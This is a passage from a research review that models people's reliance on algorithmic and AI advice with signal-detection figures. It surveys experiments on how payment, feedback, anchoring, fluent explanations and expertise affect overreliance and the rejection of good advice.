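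Doubt varies from question to question along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 when the adviser is right and d when the adviser is wrong. So d measures discrimination, while t measures the person's general readiness to accept advice. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, then

wrong recommendations followed = 20 × Φ(t − d)

right recommendations rejected = 80 × (1 − Φ(t))

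| Discrimination (d) | Threshold (t) | Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | Right advice rejected, out of 80 | Correct answers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 13.8 | 5.3 | 80.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 24.7 | 69.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 88.5 |

Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 more than halves overreliance. But the person then rejects 19 more right recommendations and fewer than 8 more wrong ones, and ends up well below the 80 correct answers they would get by copying everything. Raising d from 1 to 2 instead reduces overreliance by the same amount without making the person reject any more right advice.

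When d is 1, the threshold that gives the most correct answers is about 1.9. The person then follows about 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations and gets 81.4 answers right. They can't do any better with the doubts they have, although an 81% follow rate on wrong advice would look alarming in a results table.

That assumes both mistakes are equally harmful. If following a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might when the adviser clears a patient who has cancer, the best threshold drops to about −0.4. The person then follows fewer than 2 wrong recommendations but rejects 53 of the 80 right ones.

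To follow only one of the 20 wrong recommendations, the person would have to reject 59 right ones if d is 1, 29 if d is 2, and 7 if d is 3. In this model, they could avoid every wrong recommendation only by ignoring the adviser altogether.

### When people abandon a good rule

Experiments with simple statistical rules suggest that people do reject good advice. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, showed people the grades of 20 students and asked them to predict which students had won honours. They also gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time, told them how accurate it was, and warned them that it would be hard to beat.

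*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999), a review of 74 studies, reports that unpaid people mostly used the formula and got 66% right, while people paid 10 cents a prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. The review's table gives different figures, 70% without payment and 64% or 66% under two payment schemes, but paid people were less accurate in both sets of figures.

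Payment probably reduced overreliance here, because people who override a formula more often follow fewer of its mistakes. If people were equally likely to override right and wrong predictions, 66% accuracy would mean that unpaid people overrode the formula 10% of the time, and 63% accuracy would mean that paid people overrode it 17.5% of the time. Over predictions for 20 students, payment would then have led each person to reject an average of about 0.5 more wrong predictions and one more right prediction. If a study counted only the wrong advice people followed, payment would appear to have helped.

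Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, had people sort companies' bonds into four rating categories using three financial measures. Some also had a decision aid, a score for each bond. In the paid groups, the top 2 of 51 people won a prize worth about $121 in 1997 money. Camerer and Hogarth give the average number of correct ratings:

| | No prize | Prize |
|---|---|---|
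| Without the aid | 4.64 | 5.58 |
| With the aid | 6.38 | 6.04 |

Feedback (5.55) and having to justify ratings in writing (5.31) also helped people without the aid. The small drop among people with the aid could be due to chance if each group had about 51 people. Chance is much less likely to explain why the prize helped one group and not the other.

The prize may also have given people a reason to override good advice. Someone who copies the aid ties with everyone else who copies it, so anyone who wants to finish in the top two has to depart from it and hope to be lucky. The scores of people with the aid were more spread out when there was a prize. However, people paid 10 cents a prediction in the honours experiment had no such reason to gamble, and their accuracy fell as well. Camerer and Hogarth expect results like these to be controversial and suggest trying to replicate them.

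Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tested feedback with 114 students. The students judged whether respondents to a real survey thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to die by suicide, using five facts about each respondent, such as age and religious attendance. About half of the students could click a button to see an equation's prediction, which was right about three-quarters of the time. Those who received feedback on each of the first 120 cases clicked the button on 30% of trials, compared with 43% for those who received none, a difference that could be due to chance.

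When a student's answer differed from the equation's, the student was right about a quarter of the time. The equation was wrong about a quarter of the time overall, so disagreeing at random would have done just as well. In the terms of the worked example, d was close to zero, although in many of these cases the students hadn't looked at the equation's answer. Feedback didn't make students better at knowing when to disagree, but it did make them less confident. Students without feedback thought afterwards that they had been right in 61% of the disagreements, compared with 49% for students with feedback.

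Feedback can also lead people to reject a good adviser entirely. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to play an admissions officer and forecast how business students had ranked among their classmates. Some first went through 15 forecasts with feedback on a statistical model's forecasts, their own or both, while others skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

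In five such experiments, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Jones and colleagues' participants seem to have done the opposite, because they followed an assistant more after feedback showed that it had been right. But that assistant had made no mistakes. A model that forecasts percentiles is nearly always off by something, so people who get feedback on even a very good model see many errors. Dietvorst and colleagues also made people choose once whether to use the model for all ten forecasts. That choice reflects people's general readiness to rely on the model, but it can't show whether they could tell its good forecasts from its bad ones.

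### When payment and feedback improve both decisions

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received payment and feedback followed less of the chatbot's wrong advice and slightly more of its right advice. Their follow rates can be converted into the terms of the worked example:

d = z(follow rate on right advice) − z(follow rate on wrong advice)

Here z is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. Without payment and feedback, d was about 0.3 and the threshold about 1.2. With them, d was about 1.2 and the threshold about 1.4. People rejected far more wrong advice even though they were, if anything, more willing to accept advice in general. These figures are rough because they pool people who may have differed a lot and who chose when to consult the chatbot.

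Camerer and Hogarth offer a way to predict where this will happen. They compare mental effort to labour and skills to capital, and argue that more effort improves results only if the person has the right skills for the task. Someone who thinks harder about the bat-and-ball problem can notice that the prices don't add up, but people predicting honours have no better method than the formula, so they use the extra thought to second-guess it. The argument also fits the findings that higher pay reduced overreliance in the mazes, while a fine for errors did not reduce it in the hotel reviews.

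Other measures have also had mixed results. In Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 experiments, the measures tested improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

Feedback can also lead people to use a good adviser more, if it makes the comparison for them. *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task* (1995) reports that people used a decision rule more after seeing a summary of how well they did with and without it. In Sieck and Arkes's third experiment, fuller feedback on students' overconfidence led them to use the equation more and judge better. This kind of feedback helps someone who has been overriding a good adviser at random, but it doesn't help them find the adviser's remaining errors.

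### Too much trust, or trust on the wrong occasions?

A person who follows wrong advice may trust the adviser too much in general, or may trust it about the right amount but on the wrong occasions. Guo and colleagues separate these errors by comparing people with an ideal chooser who has the same information. They call the first reliance loss and the second discrimination loss.

In the worked example, suppose an ideal chooser could use the information on the screen to reach a d of 2, while the person reaches only 1. Counting one point per correct answer, and rounding, the losses are:

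| Person's threshold | Person's score | Ideal score with the same number of overrides | Ideal score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 81 | 88 | 89 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 78 | 89 | 11 | 9 |

The person with the higher threshold follows 14 of the 20 wrong recommendations, but hardly any of their loss comes from trusting the adviser too much. If a warning lowered their threshold to 0.5, their reliance loss would rise from 1 point to 11, and their discrimination loss would not improve.

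Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission test questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected that overreliance had stopped the AI's explanations from improving results. People did follow the AI more often than an ideal chooser would have, but this worsened their results very little. Following it on the wrong questions did much more harm.

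Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a set of hotel-review judgments in which the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal chooser would have done barely better than someone who always copied it. People had little to gain from resisting wrong advice, because they could seldom have replaced it with anything better.

The benchmark probably makes people look worse than they are. Hardly any two cases in these experiments were identical, so Guo and colleagues' main analysis assumes the ideal chooser knows which answer was right every time. No real person could know that, so the assumption inflates discrimination loss. They report that a more cautious analysis, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions. Discrimination loss can also come from misjudging either the adviser or oneself, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two. Sieck and Arkes's students seem to have misjudged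 themselves, since they knew roughly how accurate the equation was.

### Justified trust and errors people can't see

Poor discrimination describes the problem without explaining it. People might be unable to see the error, unwilling to look for it, or already settled on an answer. The main explanations predict different changes in how often people follow wrong advice:

| Explanation | With a time limit | With payment | With feedback |
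|---|---|---|---|
| Justified trust in a usually good adviser | More, if haste makes people worse on their own | Little change | Less for a bad adviser, more for a good one |
| Inability to spot the error | Little change | Little change, despite more effort | A slow fall, if the errors have a pattern |
| Effort of checking | More | Less | Less, if people had overrated the adviser |
| Anchoring on the first answer seen | More if the advice comes first, less if it comes second | Little change | Little change |
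| Confidence raised by fluent text | More | Little change | Less, once results contradict the text |
| Stable differences between people | The same people follow most | The same people follow most | The same people follow most |

Justified trust explains the feedback results well. Jones and colleagues' participants were about three times as likely to follow a wrong answer from an assistant that had always been right until then as from one that had always been wrong. Justified trust also fits the alien puzzle results, since people in a hurry had good reason to defer.

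But it can't explain why Skitka's students followed most of the aid's wrong directives even though they could see correct gauges. It also doesn't easily explain why people who received payment and feedback still followed 58% of the wrong answers they saw from Shaw and Nave's chatbot. These people did better alone than the chatbot did, and most of them would soon have seen the chatbot make a mistake.

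About half of that 58% may be due to people being unable to spot the error. People in this group got 37% of the puzzles right after seeing a wrong answer, compared with 64% alone, so the wrong advice led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100. If that whole drop came from following the advice, the other 31 or so wrong answers they followed were on puzzles they would have got wrong anyway. This estimate is rough because each person did only one puzzle alone and people chose when to consult the chatbot.

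An inability to find errors could also explain the hotel review results, where a fine made people try harder but didn't make them more accurate. It doesn't explain the maze results, because people who found more errors at higher pay must have been able to find some of them at lower pay but didn't make the effort.

### Effort and anchoring

The maze results match what the cost-benefit inequality predicts if people defer to save effort. Camerer and Hogarth's review found that paying people something instead of nothing changed their average performance more often than raising an existing payment did, which suggests a limit to how much payment can reduce such deference. A modest bonus may therefore produce most of the useful effort that payment can achieve.

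Saving effort doesn't always mean deferring, though. Sieck and Arkes's students could have saved the most effort by ignoring the facts about each person and copying the equation's answer, yet on most trials they didn't look at it. Weighing advice against one's own judgment also takes effort, as Wolczynski and colleagues point out. A dislike of effort leads to overreliance only when copying the adviser is easier than ignoring it. That is usually true of a chatbot's answer to a puzzle, but less so of an alert that interrupts a doctor who has already decided.

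Anchoring explains the time-limit results better than the other explanations, because only anchoring predicts that haste will have opposite effects depending on whether the advice or the person's own answer comes first. But anchoring alone doesn't explain why people who received feedback cared a great deal about an adviser's record.

Payment seems to weaken anchoring without removing it. Camerer and Hogarth list an experiment by Wright and Anderson in which people estimated probabilities after seeing a random high or low number. The two groups' estimates differed by 0.235 without payment and 0.160 with it, so about two-thirds of the effect remained.

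Asking people to answer first also seems to solve only part of the problem. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction came closer to following it the right number of times than those who saw it at the start (a lower reliance loss), but they were no better at choosing when to follow it (a slightly higher discrimination loss).

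### Fluent text and differences between people

A chatbot's well-written explanation may make people feel sure of a wrong answer. If so, payment should do little to reduce deference, because people who feel sure see nothing to gain by checking. This fits the results on the film questions, where paid people with access to the AI were far more confident than accurate.

However, students in Skitka's study followed short directives with no explanation, and radiologists followed wrong suggested categories for breast X-rays, so people overrely on advice even without fluent text. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, written justifications also made no reliable difference to which AI verdicts people accepted. Fluent text may add to overreliance, but there is little direct evidence of how much. A better test would give people the same wrong answer in fluent and clumsy wording, and measure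 their confidence and how often they accept it.

An average follow rate can also hide large differences between people. Skitka's students followed 65% of the wrong directives on average. If every student had had a 65% chance of following each one, independent of the others, about 8% would have followed all six, but nearly a quarter did. Some people evidently deferred much more consistently than others, at least during one session.

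Attitudes may be part of the reason. Among Sieck and Arkes's students who could see the equation, those with a more favourable view of statistics looked at it more often (a correlation of 0.54). But the researchers measured attitudes after the task, as Shaw and Nave did with trust, so looking at the equation could have changed the students' attitudes instead.

Expertise can lead people to reject good advice. Sieck and Arkes describe another experiment by Arkes and colleagues, in which people had to say which of three baseball players had won an award in each of 19 seasons. The researchers told them that always choosing the player whose team had finished highest would be right about 75% of the time. People who knew more about baseball used this rule less, felt more confident and got fewer answers right.

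Stable differences between people can't explain the average level of overreliance, but they affect who benefits from a remedy. A warning that makes people more cautious could help someone who copies every answer, but would probably make the baseball experts do even worse. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, answering before seeing the advice helped people who overrelied more do better on hard cases, and made little difference to everyone else's accuracy.
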